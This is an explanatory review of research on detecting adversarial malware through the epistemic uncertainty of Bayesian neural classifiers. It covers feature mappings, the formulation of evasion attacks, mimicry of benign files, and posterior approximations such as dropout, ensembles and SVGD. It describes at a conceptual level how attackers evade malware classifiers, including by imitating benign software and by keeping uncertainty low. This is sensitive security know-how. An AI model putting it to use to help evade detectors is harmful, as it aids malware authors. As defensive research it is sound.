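# Detecting adversarial malware with the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian classifiers

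## Malware classifiers, evasion and two kinds of uncertainty

A malware classifier labels a file malicious or benign based on features extracted from it. Antivirus products use such classifiers alongside file signatures and hand-written rules. Attackers create adversarial malware by altering malware so that a classifier labels it benign but it still works. The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on these altered examples. *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware For Free* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes learning a distribution over neural networks and flagging a file when networks drawn from that distribution disagree strongly about it. The disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from a lack of relevant training data.

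Researchers disagree about whether a classifier's uncertainty can reveal adversarial malware. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, tested 24 Android malware detectors and concluded that uncertainty helps when software changes over time but fails against evasion attacks. Doan and colleagues (2024) reported that one way of approximating a Bayesian classifier's posterior distribution separates adversarial Android malware from benign apps very well.

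### From file to prediction

The detectors in this dispute use static analysis, which examines a file without running it. A neural network takes a fixed-length list of numbers as input, so the detector first applies a feature mapping φ. This mapping turns a file z from the problem space (the set of real files, such as Android apps, Windows executables and PDFs) into a vector x = φ(z) in the feature space. The classifier receives only x, so two files with the same vector get the same prediction, however different they are otherwise.

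*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) introduced a common way to map an Android app to a vector. It collects eight sets of text strings from the app. Four come from the manifest, where the app declares the hardware components it needs, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the system messages ("intents") it listens for. The other four come from the disassembled code: calls to functions protected by a permission, the permissions those calls use, calls that often occur in malware, and network addresses. Each distinct string in the dataset becomes one coordinate of the vector, which is 1 if the app contains the string and 0 otherwise. The original study had about 545,000 coordinates.

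An app that sends premium-rate text messages therefore has a 1 for the permission SEND_SMS and for the hardware component android.hardware.telephony. Nearly all its other coordinates are 0, because an app contains only a tiny share of the strings in the dataset. The vector shows that the app can send messages, but not how many it sends or to whom. Arp and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these features, which caught 94% of malware while raising a false alarm on 1% of benign apps. The 94% figure dates from 2014 and applies to the malware of that time.

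*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) did the same for Windows portable executables, the format of ordinary Windows programs and libraries. EMBER has eight groups of features. Five require parsing the file: general properties such as its size, header fields, imported functions, exported functions, and the properties of the file's sections. The other three, which do not require parsing, are a histogram of byte values, a joint histogram of byte values and local entropy, and statistics on readable strings. Because there is no fixed number of function names, EMBER uses the hashing trick, in which a hash function assigns each name to one of a fixed number of bins (1,024 for imported functions), so two unrelated functions can land in the same bin.

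Version 2 of the features consists of 2,381 numbers, many of them sizes, counts and frequencies, unlike DREBIN's zeros and ones. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) raised this to 2,568 and added partial support for other formats, including Android apps and PDFs. The older set is still in use. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes EMBER as a widely used benchmark and attacks a classifier trained on the 2018 data.

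Doan and colleagues use the same kind of classifier for the Android, Windows and PDF features, a feed-forward network taken from *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020). It has three blocks. Each block multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, rescales the result to a standard range (layer normalisation), applies a non-linear function (ELU), and during training sets some of the values to zero at random (dropout). A final layer converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability that the file is malicious. They typically label the file malicious if the number is 0.5 or above.

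### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave the formulation of evasion that Doan and colleagues adopt. Let h_mal(x) and h_ben(x) be the classifier's scores for the two labels. The attacker's objective is the difference

f(x) = h_mal(x) − h_ben(x),

which is negative exactly when the classifier labels x benign. Starting from the vector x of a malicious file, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes f as small as possible:

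δ* = arg min f(x + δ), subject to δ ⊨ Ω.

The symbol Ω stands for the feature-space constraints, and δ ⊨ Ω means that δ satisfies them. The attack succeeds if f(x + δ*) < 0. An attacker who wants a margin of safety can require f(x + δ*) < −κ for some positive κ. Such a high-confidence attack moves the sample deeper into the benign region instead of just across the decision boundary.

Ω usually includes an attack budget ε, the largest change allowed to the feature vector. Doan and colleagues measure the change on Android by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes over all coordinates. On DREBIN's features, this norm counts the strings that appear or disappear, so ε = 30 allows at most thirty such changes. Another common constraint allows only additions, because deleting a permission or a function call is likely to break the malware.

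### Why the attacker needs more than a vector

The solution x + δ* is a list of numbers, and nobody can install a list of numbers. To get a program out of it the attacker would have to run the feature mapping backwards, and for software φ has no inverse. Many files share a vector, and many vectors belong to no file at all. Nor is φ differentiable, so the attacker cannot follow the classifier's gradient back to the bytes, as is possible with the pixels of an image. The search has to run over transformations T of the real file z, and Pierazzi and colleagues name four constraints on them:

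- Available transformations: what the attacker is able to change automatically. An attacker might, for instance, only add code and never remove any.
- Preserved semantics: the altered file must still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so the definition relies on a suite of tests that both files have to pass.
- Plausibility: a person who inspects the file should take it for an ordinary one. This usually needs human judgement.
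- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive whatever cleaning the defender applies before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs. A permission that the app requests but never uses is a cheap disguise, and a defender can strip it out just as cheaply.

Together these make up the problem-space constraints Γ. (Doan and colleagues use the letter Ω for them, which is confusing if one reads the two papers side by side.) Meeting them changes features that the attacker had no wish to change. Adding one function call may mean adding valid arguments for it and importing the code it depends on, all of which leave marks in the vector. Pierazzi and colleagues call these marks side-effect features, written η, and the attack becomes

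arg min over T of f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ* + η), subject to T(z) ⊨ Γ.

The side effects do not follow a gradient, so they may help or hurt the attacker. They cannot improve on the best possible feature-space attack, because the classifier's confidence on any working file is at most its highest confidence on any feature vector.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints Ω. A detector that withstood every allowed change to the vector would therefore withstand every working file. This is the main reason for testing defences on bare vectors, which are much quicker to produce than apps. However, the guarantee requires withstanding every allowed change, and an experiment tries only those that a few search algorithms find. A feature-space attack also does not guarantee a problem-space attack, because a vector that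 fools the classifier may not correspond to any program that runs.

The budget, which caps how many features an attacker may change, is also somewhat questionable. None of the four constraints includes such a cap, and Pierazzi and colleagues argue that limiting the size of the perturbation matters less for real files than for vectors. An attacker who can add a hundred harmless strings to an app without breaking it has no reason to add only thirty.

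### What the attacker knows

Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge in terms of four items: the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four and can compute the objective f on the real detector. Doan and colleagues assume such an attacker. The assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

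An attacker with limited knowledge of the detector builds a substitute model. They may know the features and the algorithm but have to gather their own data, so the substitute network has different weights, or they may have to guess the algorithm as well. They then optimise the file against the substitute and submit it to the real detector. This transfer attack works only to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. It may fail because the substitute is poor rather than because the detector is strong, so resistance to transfer attacks is weaker evidence for a defence than resistance to attacks on the detector itself.

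In this scheme, an attacker with perfect knowledge knows about any defence in place but does not necessarily attack it. The objective f above contains only the two class scores and no term for uncertainty, so an attacker could know every weight of a Bayesian detector and still not try to keep the uncertainty low. An attack that does try to keep it low is an adaptive attack.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

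Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more data would not remove it. Suppose two Android apps have the same DREBIN vector, and both read text messages and forward them to the same cloud host. One is a backup tool the phone's owner installed on purpose, and the other is spyware. If half of the training apps with this vector are malicious, the right prediction is a 50% chance of malware, even after ten thousand more examples. A richer feature mapping might distinguish the two apps, so aleatoric uncertainty always depends on the features in use.

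Labels are also noisy, because dataset builders derive them from antivirus verdicts using different thresholds. Anderson and Roth labelled a Windows file malicious if more than 40 products flagged it and benign if none did, and for that reason call their dataset relatively easy. Joyce and colleagues require detections from five products without known business ties. A file flagged by a dozen products could therefore count as malware in their dataset but be excluded from Anderson and Roth's.

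Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the right model that the training data don't resolve. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) explains it using the posterior, the probability distribution over network weights given the training data. Quite different weights can fit the training data equally well. They must give similar answers where training files are dense, but can give conflicting answers where there are none.

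A new malware family is a natural example of a source of epistemic uncertainty. The test period of EMBER2024 contains 2,709 files from 75 families that never occur in its training period. The classifier has had no examples of these families, and a few hundred would fix that. The files themselves need not be ambiguous, and an analyst might recognise them at once. Nguyen and colleagues found that files from unseen families tend to have higher uncertainty. The same might be true of adversarial malware, if altering a file moves it away from anything in the training set.

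A single network's output cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. An output of 99% is the probability of the label given x and one particular set of weights. It does not reflect how many other sets of weights would have fitted the training data just as well, or what they would have predicted for this file. A network trained the same way with a different random seed might give 20%. The output can also rise as a file moves further from the training data, because the last step turns an unbounded score into a probability. A score of 4.6 gives 99%, and if an unusual file doubles the score to 9.2, the output rises to 99.99%. Doan and colleagues likewise point out that even an output of 100% is compatible with large uncertainty.

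A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 99% of the files it rates as 99% likely to be malicious are malicious. Li and colleagues note that the raw outputs of deep networks are usually poorly calibrated. Even for a well-calibrated detector, calibration holds only on average over files like those used to measure it, and an attacker's files do not come from that population.

### The ROC curve and the AUC

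A defender can turn an uncertainty score into an alarm by flagging every file that scores above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial files that get flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of benign files that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all thresholds, and the AUC is the area under this curve. The AUC equals the chance that a random adversarial file scores higher than a random benign one, which is 50% if the scores are pure chance. For example, if two adversarial files score 0.5 and 0.3, and three benign files score 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the adversarial file scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%.

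Doan and colleagues use adversarial malware as the positives and benign test files as the negatives, leaving out unaltered malware. The AUC also averages over impractical thresholds. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the acceptable false positive rate for antivirus products is at most 0.1%, which covers only the far left of the ROC curve.

Some of the reported AUCs are far below 50%. For their ordinary single network, Doan and colleagues used the entropy of the output as the score, which is highest when the output is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. Against projected gradient descent, a feature-space attack that follows the gradient of the objective in steps while staying within the budget, the AUC was 13.56% at ε = 30. This means that in about 86 of 100 pairs of one attacked and one benign file, the benign file had the higher entropy. The network was usually more certain about the attacked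 file, as one would expect from an attack that pushes f well below zero.

Inverting the score to flag the files with the lowest entropy would give an AUC of about 86% against this attack. But it would do worse than chance against the problem-space attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, where the original score had an AUC of 69.62% at the same budget and with the same network.

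## Why adversarial malware tends to land where training data are sparse

Flagging uncertain files can expose adversarial malware only if altered files end up where the classifier lacks training data. Doan and colleagues adopt this as their hypothesis. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training files cover only part of the feature space. A hundred yes-or-no features already allow about 10^30 different vectors, and the Android dataset in their experiments has about 152,000 apps.
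2. Elsewhere the data leave the weights undetermined, so networks that fit equally well can disagree.
3. An attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier label the file benign without breaking it.
4. Such a change puts a few features of benign software into a file that otherwise looks malicious, and few or no training files have that combination.

If all this holds, networks drawn from the posterior will disagree about the altered file, and the defender can flag it.

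The idea comes from work on images. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) starts from the hypothesis that natural images lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. Adversarial images would lie off this surface, where no training data constrain the model's predictions. Distance to the manifold is hard to measure directly, so Smith and Gal use the uncertainty of a Bayesian classifier as a proxy.

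Attacks are likely to produce unusual vectors because a classifier's score estimates how likely a label is for a given vector, not how common that vector is. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a study of PDF malware first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who simply follows the gradient of the score may therefore end up among vectors that real files almost never have. Training puts little constraint on the score there, which is a problem for the attacker as well as the defender, because the attacker can't be confident that such a file will evade the real detector.

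The premise that attackers make the smallest change that evades detection is weaker. They can't change the malware arbitrarily, because it has to keep working, but they don't have to stop as soon as they cross the decision boundary. Biggio and colleagues recommend a high-confidence attack, because a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch a file that has only just crossed.

How far an attacker lowers a file's malware probability affects how much the networks disagree. Suppose ten networks give an altered file an average malware probability of 0.01. Their probabilities add up to 0.1, so none can be above 0.1, and all ten networks classify the file as benign. As Smith and Gal note, a confident average always implies low disagreement. If the attacker fools only one network by a wide margin, the others may still disagree, but fooling the average by a wide margin leaves too little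 disagreement to reveal the attack.

### An example with two features

Suppose a detector adds up one weight for each feature an app has and turns the total score s into a malware probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Two of the features, C and D, are strings from the same software library. Every benign training app contains both, and every malicious one contains either both or neither. The training data therefore determine the sum of the two weights, which is −6, but not how it divides between them.

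A malicious app without the library has a score of +2, which the data determine well. Its malware probability is 0.881. The attacker now adds C alone, or C and D together:

| Weights of C and D | Malware probability with C added | With C and D added |
|---|---|---|
| −6 and 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| −3 and −3 | 0.269 | 0.018 |
| 0 and −6 | 0.881 | 0.018 |

All three pairs of weights make identical predictions on every training app, so they fit the training data equally well. With C added, the three probabilities average 0.389, so the averaged detector labels the app benign and the evasion succeeds. But the three probabilities differ widely, which gives the defender a reason to flag the app.

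An attacker who targets a single network tends to encounter this kind of disagreement. The network's gradient points to C if its weights are −6 and 0, and to D if they are 0 and −6. In both cases the attacker picks the feature whose effect this network overestimates, and other networks that fit the data equally well may not overestimate it.

The altered app can be very close to the training data in distance. It differs from a malicious training app by a single string, the smallest possible change in the L1 norm. The networks disagree because no training app had C without D, and a simple measure of distance can miss this.

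*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) gives a general version of the result. If a weight has no effect on any training prediction, and the prior (the distribution over weights before training) treats it as independent of the other weights, its posterior equals its prior. The result extends to any linear dependence between features. In the example, C and D always take the same value in training, so the difference between their weights keeps its prior distribution. The paper describes this effect as a danger because arbitrary weights make predictions worse on unfamiliar data, but the uncertainty detector uses it to flag possible adversarial malware.

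The classifier's uncertainty about the app therefore depends on the prior. Suppose the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Once the data have fixed the sum at −6, the weight of C has mean −3 and standard deviation σ/√2. For σ = 3, weights within one standard deviation of the mean give the app with C alone a malware probability between 0.04 and 0.75. For σ = 1, the range is 0.15 to 0.43. Only the prior differs between the two cases, and the training data cannot show which prior is right.

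If the attacker makes one more change and adds D as well, the detectors no longer disagree. All three now give the app a malware probability of 0.018, although it is still malware. Low uncertainty means that the training data largely determine the prediction, but the prediction can still be wrong, as it is here. The uncertainty score detects gaps in the training data, so it does not flag malware that resembles apps in that data.

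Neural networks might still disagree somewhat about the second app. If no malicious training app contained the library, the combination of malicious code with C and D is also new. The simple detector has no separate weight for this combination, but a neural network can represent such interactions between features, and the training data may not determine them. Experiments would have to show whether the networks disagree enough to raise an alarm.

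### A proof for idealised networks

In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) proved that a Bayesian neural network with certain ideal properties cannot have adversarial examples. They call a prediction confident if the probability of one class is above 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.1 and is unrelated to the attack budget. An adversarial example is either an input far from the training data that the model labels confidently, or a slightly altered input whose confident label differs from the confident label of the original.

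The theorem needs these assumptions:

- No training input has both labels.
- The network's output does not change under any transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged. For images these might include shifts and small distortions.
- Every network in the posterior fits the training data perfectly, with an output of exactly 0 or 1 on each training input and on all its transformed copies.
- The output varies continuously. Around each training input there is then a ball of nearby inputs on which the averaged prediction stays confident and keeps the same label.
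- Outside all of these balls, the networks disagree strongly. Their mutual information, the measure of disagreement, is higher than H(ε), the entropy of a prediction with probability ε. For ε = 0.1 this is 0.47 bits, where the maximum is 1 bit.

The proof has two cases. An input inside a ball gets the same label as the training input at its centre, so the attack has not changed the label. For an input outside the balls, write p for the averaged prediction and I for the mutual information. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, which gives

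H(p) ≥ I > H(ε).

Entropy is highest at p = 0.5 and falls as p approaches 0 or 1, so an entropy above H(ε) means p lies between ε and 1 − ε. A prediction in that range isn't confident, so the input does not count as adversarial.

The theorem assumes high uncertainty everywhere outside the balls, which comes close to assuming its conclusion, and Gal and Smith say they do not prove that such a network exists. Outside the balls, the theorem guarantees only that the network is uncertain, not that it labels every altered input correctly.

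The requirement about transformations addresses an earlier objection. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million random points from two concentric spheres, one for each class, and still found adversarial examples exactly on the spheres, where data were dense. Gal and Smith reply that a network whose output does not change under rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every other point correctly. Without the right invariances, adversarial examples can also occur among ordinary data.

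Real malware detectors break several of the proof's assumptions. For example, two apps with the same DREBIN vector can have different labels, in which case no network can fit both perfectly. Gal and Smith think this problem can be fixed by basing the proof on mutual information instead of entropy.

The missing invariance is a more serious problem. An attacker chooses changes that leave malware malicious, so a detector with the required invariance would ignore them and have little need for an uncertainty score. In the example above, adding the library never changes whether an app is malware, so an invariant detector would have to give C and D weights of zero and would lose a clue that helps it classify ordinary apps. Gal and Smith concede that even defining the right transformations is very difficult for real data.

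Yes-or-no features cause another problem with the balls, because any two different vectors of zeros and ones are at least 1 apart. If the balls have a radius of 1 or less, each contains only one possible app vector, and the detector must be uncertain about every app whose vector it hasn't seen in training or as a transformed copy, so it would flag a lot of benign software. Larger balls avoid this, but they can let an attacker change a feature without raising the uncertainty.

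Gal and Smith tested how close a real network can come to the ideal. They generated 5,000 images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 from a model with a known density, so they could compute how typical each image was. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that researchers treat as the gold standard for small networks. The mutual information rose as the density fell. In a separate test with an ordinary network, the density of the images fell as the attack altered them.

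Gal and Smith then ran an attack that had won a 2017 competition. At the larger of two limits on how much the image could change, it altered the predicted label of 97% of images for an ordinary network and 32% for the Bayesian one. Random noise of the same size altered 23% of the Bayesian network's labels, so the attack did only slightly better than noise. These results support the theory under favourable conditions, with simple images and a sampling method that scales poorly to large amounts of data. With dropout, an approximation that needs less computation, Gal and Smith found "holes", regions far from the training data where the networks' predictions still agreed.

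### Where attacked inputs actually lie

Some direct evidence comes from Android malware. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) used a statistical test to compare attacked inputs with training data, on DREBIN's Android apps as well as on handwritten digits and medical data. The test uses the function whose average differs most between the two groups. About 50 attacked inputs were enough to show that they came from a different distribution than the training data.

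This result is weaker than the hypothesis requires, because two groups can differ in how often common features occur even if every member looks ordinary. The test also doesn't work on individual files. To detect single adversarial inputs, the researchers trained a classifier with an extra class for them, which requires adversarial examples during training. It assigned more than 80% of attacked inputs to that class on two of the three datasets. The researchers note in a footnote that later work defeated this approach with stronger attacks that need more computation.

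Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, tested uncertainty itself using Gaussian processes, which are Bayesian models that use a distribution over functions instead of network weights. With the settings in this study, the variance of a Gaussian process's predictions is lower near training data, and the researchers expected it to be higher for attacked inputs. Only one of their four datasets contains malware. It has 439,563 PDFs, 92.5% of them benign, with 1,223 yes-or-no features. The other datasets are spam emails and two pairs of handwritten digits.

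One simple rule rejects any input whose estimate falls outside the 95% interval for ordinary test data. It worked quite well on spam, except against one family of attacks. It failed on PDFs, where it rejected a larger share of ordinary files (10.95%) than of attacked ones (0% to 10.6%, depending on the attack).

The PDF data still contained some signal. In a second type of Gaussian-process model, ordinary files had an average variance of 0.068, and attacked files had a higher average in 26 of 29 combinations of attack and source model, though most of the increases were small. The researchers had not tuned the rejection rule, so a better rule might have used these increases more effectively.

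The attacks also make the failure hard to interpret. The study measured uncertainty for all attempted attacks, including those that did not fool the classifier, and accuracy on the attacked PDFs was often above 90%. Some attacks added fractions such as 0.1 to yes-or-no features, which produces vectors that no PDF can have. Others changed only about one or two features. One change barely affects a distance measured over 1,223 features, even if it creates a combination like C without D. The study is therefore good evidence against using this kind of distance to flag attacks, but weaker evidence about disagreement between neural networks.

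Results for images are also mixed. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reviews several studies that found adversarial images off the manifold, including one by Stutz and colleagues, who regard adversarial images on the manifold as ordinary generalisation errors. But *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks restricted approximately to the manifold succeeded more often than attacks that left it, so an attack evidently does not need to leave the manifold to fool an image classifier.

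An input off the manifold may still be close to familiar data. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) distinguishes three positions for such an input: far from the class that the classifier assigns to it, near that class but well away from the decision boundary, or near the boundary and both classes. Uncertainty should be easiest to see in the first position, and an attacker who wants to avoid uncertainty has good reason to aim for the second.

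### Imitating benign software

The main counter-case is malware that imitates benign software, which is what the attacker did by adding both C and D. Biggio and colleagues built this into the attack's objective. Let g(x) be the classifier's score, which is lower for files that look more benign, and let x₁, …, xₙ be the vectors of n benign files the attacker has collected. Their attack minimises

g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

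within a limit on the total change. The function k is large when x is close to a benign file, and h sets how close it has to be. The second term therefore rewards vectors in regions with many benign files. The number λ sets the weight of this reward, and λ = 0 gives an ordinary attack on the score alone.

Biggio and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who knows the detector only through a substitute model can evade it more reliably in regions with plenty of benign data, because the substitute's predictions are more likely to match the real detector's there. Networks drawn from a posterior are also likely to make similar predictions in these regions. An attacker with limited knowledge therefore has a reason to avoid uncertain regions even if the defender doesn't measure uncertainty.

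*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* says that the attack was not very successful against neural networks without the imitation term, but was highly successful with the term and perfect knowledge of the detector. Attacks on those networks therefore did poorly in sparse regions. The result shows that imitation can fool a classifier, but the networks were small by present standards and Biggio and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, so it does not show that imitation would escape a Bayesian detector.

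Attackers can imitate benign files without using the detector's gradient. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) describes an attack on PDF detectors in which the attacker merges each malicious file's features with those of 30 benign files, one at a time. The attacker keeps the result that best evades the detector and runs it in a sandbox to check that it is still malicious. An earlier version of the attack evaded PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDFs. Li and colleagues also included imitation attacks in their tests of Android detectors.

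Malware can imitate benignware only so closely. Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker cannot feasibly remove content from a PDF, so the merged file keeps its malicious features and gains benign ones. The training data may contain no benign file with that mixture, and networks could disagree about it for the reason given above. Imitation also takes more changes than the minimum needed to cross the decision boundary, so a strict limit on changes would hinder it, but real attackers have no fixed limit. They can also search directly for working files on which the networks agree.

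## How the distribution over networks is approximated

The posterior for the weights of C and D in the earlier example is simple enough to work out by hand. A neural network has far too many weights for that. A first layer of just 100 units on EMBER's 2,381 features already has 238,100. Bayes' rule still defines the posterior:

p(θ | data) = p(θ) × ∏ p(y | x, θ) / Z.

Here θ is a complete set of weights and p(θ) is the prior. The product has one factor for each training file, the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the file's correct label. Z is the integral of the numerator over all θ, and dividing by it makes the posterior integrate to 1.

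Computing the numerator for a single θ takes one pass over the training data, but Z is intractable. Even if each of those 238,100 weights could take only two values, Z would be a sum of 2^238,100 terms. The posterior of a neural network also has many separate peaks, so describing the region around one peak is not enough. Practical approximations rely on Z being the same for all θ, so it cancels in the ratio of the posterior at two sets of weights and drops out of the gradient of the log posterior.

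To classify a file, a Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of n weight samples:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | data) dθ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ p(y | x, θᵢ).

Doan and colleagues use n = 10 for every method, following Li and colleagues. So few samples can easily miss rare disagreement between networks. If networks holding 5% of the posterior probability would call a file malicious, ten independent samples include none of them about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

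Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow method from Gal and Smith's experiment, moves through weight space step by step, and it is hard to tell when it has run long enough. The malware studies therefore use faster approximations.

### Variational inference with Gaussian weights

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(θ) and adjusts q to be as close to the posterior as possible. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), the average of log(q/p) over samples from q. This is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Training maximises

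L = E_q[log p(data | θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)).

The first term rewards weights that predict the training labels well, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. L also equals log Z minus the KL divergence from q to the posterior. Since Z is constant, raising L brings q closer to the posterior, even though Z is unknown. L never exceeds log Z, and statisticians call Z the evidence, so L is called the evidence lower bound.

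In the malware studies, q gives each weight its own normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A weight sample is μ + σe, where e is noise from a standard normal distribution. This makes the sample a differentiable function of μ and σ, so ordinary backpropagation can train both. For prediction, Doan and colleagues draw ten sets of noise and average the resulting predictions.

The typical failure is overconfidence. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, attribute it to the direction of the KL divergence, which penalises q for covering weights that are very unlikely under the posterior but not for leaving out likely ones. If the posterior has two equal peaks far apart, a q that covers only one of them has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, whatever the distance between the peaks. A single normal distribution stretched over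 both would put much of its probability in the gap, and its divergence would grow with the distance, so training settles on one peak.

Separate normal distributions also cannot represent weights that depend on each other. Suppose the data fix the sum of the weights of C and D at −6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the prior for each weight has a standard deviation of 3. In the true posterior, the weight of C can vary widely as long as the weight of D compensates. If the weights are independent, one cannot compensate for the other, so wide variation in either would spoil the predictions on training apps. The best q therefore gives each weight a standard deviation of only about 0.3. For the app with C alone, weights within one standard deviation of the mean then give malware probabilities of 0.22 to 0.33 instead of roughly 0.04 to 0.75, which removes most of the disagreement that the defender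 hoped to use.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout, the random zeroing of values inside the network, normally runs only during training, where it reduces overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at prediction time, so each pass of the same file uses a different thinned network. For one layer, the weights in a pass are

W = M · diag(z),

where M is the trained weight matrix and z is a random vector of zeros and ones. Each unit with a zero in z loses its connections to the next layer. Doan and colleagues use a dropout rate of 0.5, so on average half the units are off, and run ten passes per file.

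The procedure counts as Bayesian because the thinned networks can be read as samples from a particular q, and training with dropout as variational inference with that q. Like other variational methods, it tends to fit one peak of the posterior and underestimate uncertainty. All ten networks are also thinned copies of the same weight matrices, and the amount of thinning is usually fixed in advance, although it can be learned during training.

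Too much dropout can make predictions less accurate. When Smith and Gal classified photographs of cats and dogs, averaging 20 dropout passes gave lower accuracy than running the same network once without dropout. They suspected that this was due to the high dropout rate combined with retraining only the last layers of a pre-trained network.

Li and Gal tried to reduce the overconfidence by training with a different loss, which has a parameter α. As α approaches 0, the loss becomes that of ordinary variational inference, and larger values penalise q more for missing parts of the posterior. Computing the loss takes several dropout passes for each training example, but the network doesn't have to change. They report better uncertainty estimates than with standard dropout, and higher uncertainty on adversarial images of handwritten digits.

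### Gaps in dropout's uncertainty

Smith and Gal mapped where a dropout network is uncertain. They trained a variational autoencoder on the MNIST handwritten digits. Its encoder network compresses each image to two numbers, which give a point on a plane, and its decoder network turns any point on the plane into an image. Smith and Gal then decoded points from across the plane, classified the resulting images with a dropout network, and shaded each point by the mutual information.

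The map looked reasonable close to the training digits, but further out it had regions where the thinned networks agreed confidently on how to classify unrecognizable images. The network classified one nearly nonsensical image as a 2 with high confidence. An attacker could search for such regions, and Smith and Gal suggest this may be why dropout networks remain vulnerable to attack.

They then trained several dropout networks from different random starting weights and pooled their predictions. If each network covers one peak of the posterior, several networks should cover more of it. Even with this small ensemble, the new map showed uncertainty in some regions where the predictions had been falsely confident.

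The improvement was judged by eye from one map of simple images, and the plane contains only images that the decoder can produce. Smith and Gal also point out that pooling gives every network equal weight. Pooling approximates the posterior well only if the posterior consists of many peaks of roughly equal probability and training is about equally likely to end at each.

### Ensembles from random starting weights

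A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks without trying to describe the distribution around each peak. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes training the networks with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Doan and colleagues train ten detectors this way. Li and colleagues also test a weighted average, Σ wᵢ p(y | x, θᵢ), where the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1.

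With the usual penalty on large weights, which corresponds to a normal prior, training searches for a peak of the posterior, so the ensemble members are not samples from it. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, note that nothing prevents two members from reaching the same peak. The members' diversity depends entirely on the random starting weights, the noise from training on small batches, and the number of peaks.

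This can go wrong in the detector with features C and D. C and D have the same value in every training app, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between the weights keeps its random starting value. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 3, the ensemble disagrees about the app with C alone as much as the posterior does with σ = 3. If they have a standard deviation of 0.1, members within one standard deviation of the mean give that app a malware probability between about 0.26 and 0.28. A penalty on large weights removes even this disagreement, because it pulls both weights to −3 in every member, so every member gives 0.269.

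*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) derives a similar result for models that fit their training data exactly. The variance of the ensemble's outputs for an input x is α²‖Px‖², where α is the scale of the starting weights and Px is the part of x about which the training data give no information. Young concludes that the ensemble's disagreement reflects the training procedure instead of the true epistemic uncertainty. This is a limited problem for detecting attacks, because α² scales every file's variance equally and so does not change which files have the highest variance. A defender would still have to reset the alarm threshold whenever the training settings change.

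Young also points out that more data from the same source may not reduce epistemic uncertainty. A million more apps in which C and D always occur together would not help separate their effects, but labelled apps that contain only one of them would.

### Stein variational gradient descent

Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, introduced SVGD, which trains n networks together and pushes them apart. Each network is a particle, a point in the space of all possible weights. In the version that Doan and colleagues use, the update for particle i is

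θᵢ ← θᵢ − (τ/n) Σⱼ [ k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ∇ℓ(θⱼ) − γ ∇k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ],

where τ is the step size, ℓ(θⱼ) is the loss of particle j on the training data, and both gradients are with respect to θⱼ. The kernel k measures how similar two particles are:

k(θ, θ′) = exp(−‖θ − θ′‖² / 2h²).

It equals 1 if the weights are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth h determines how quickly it falls.

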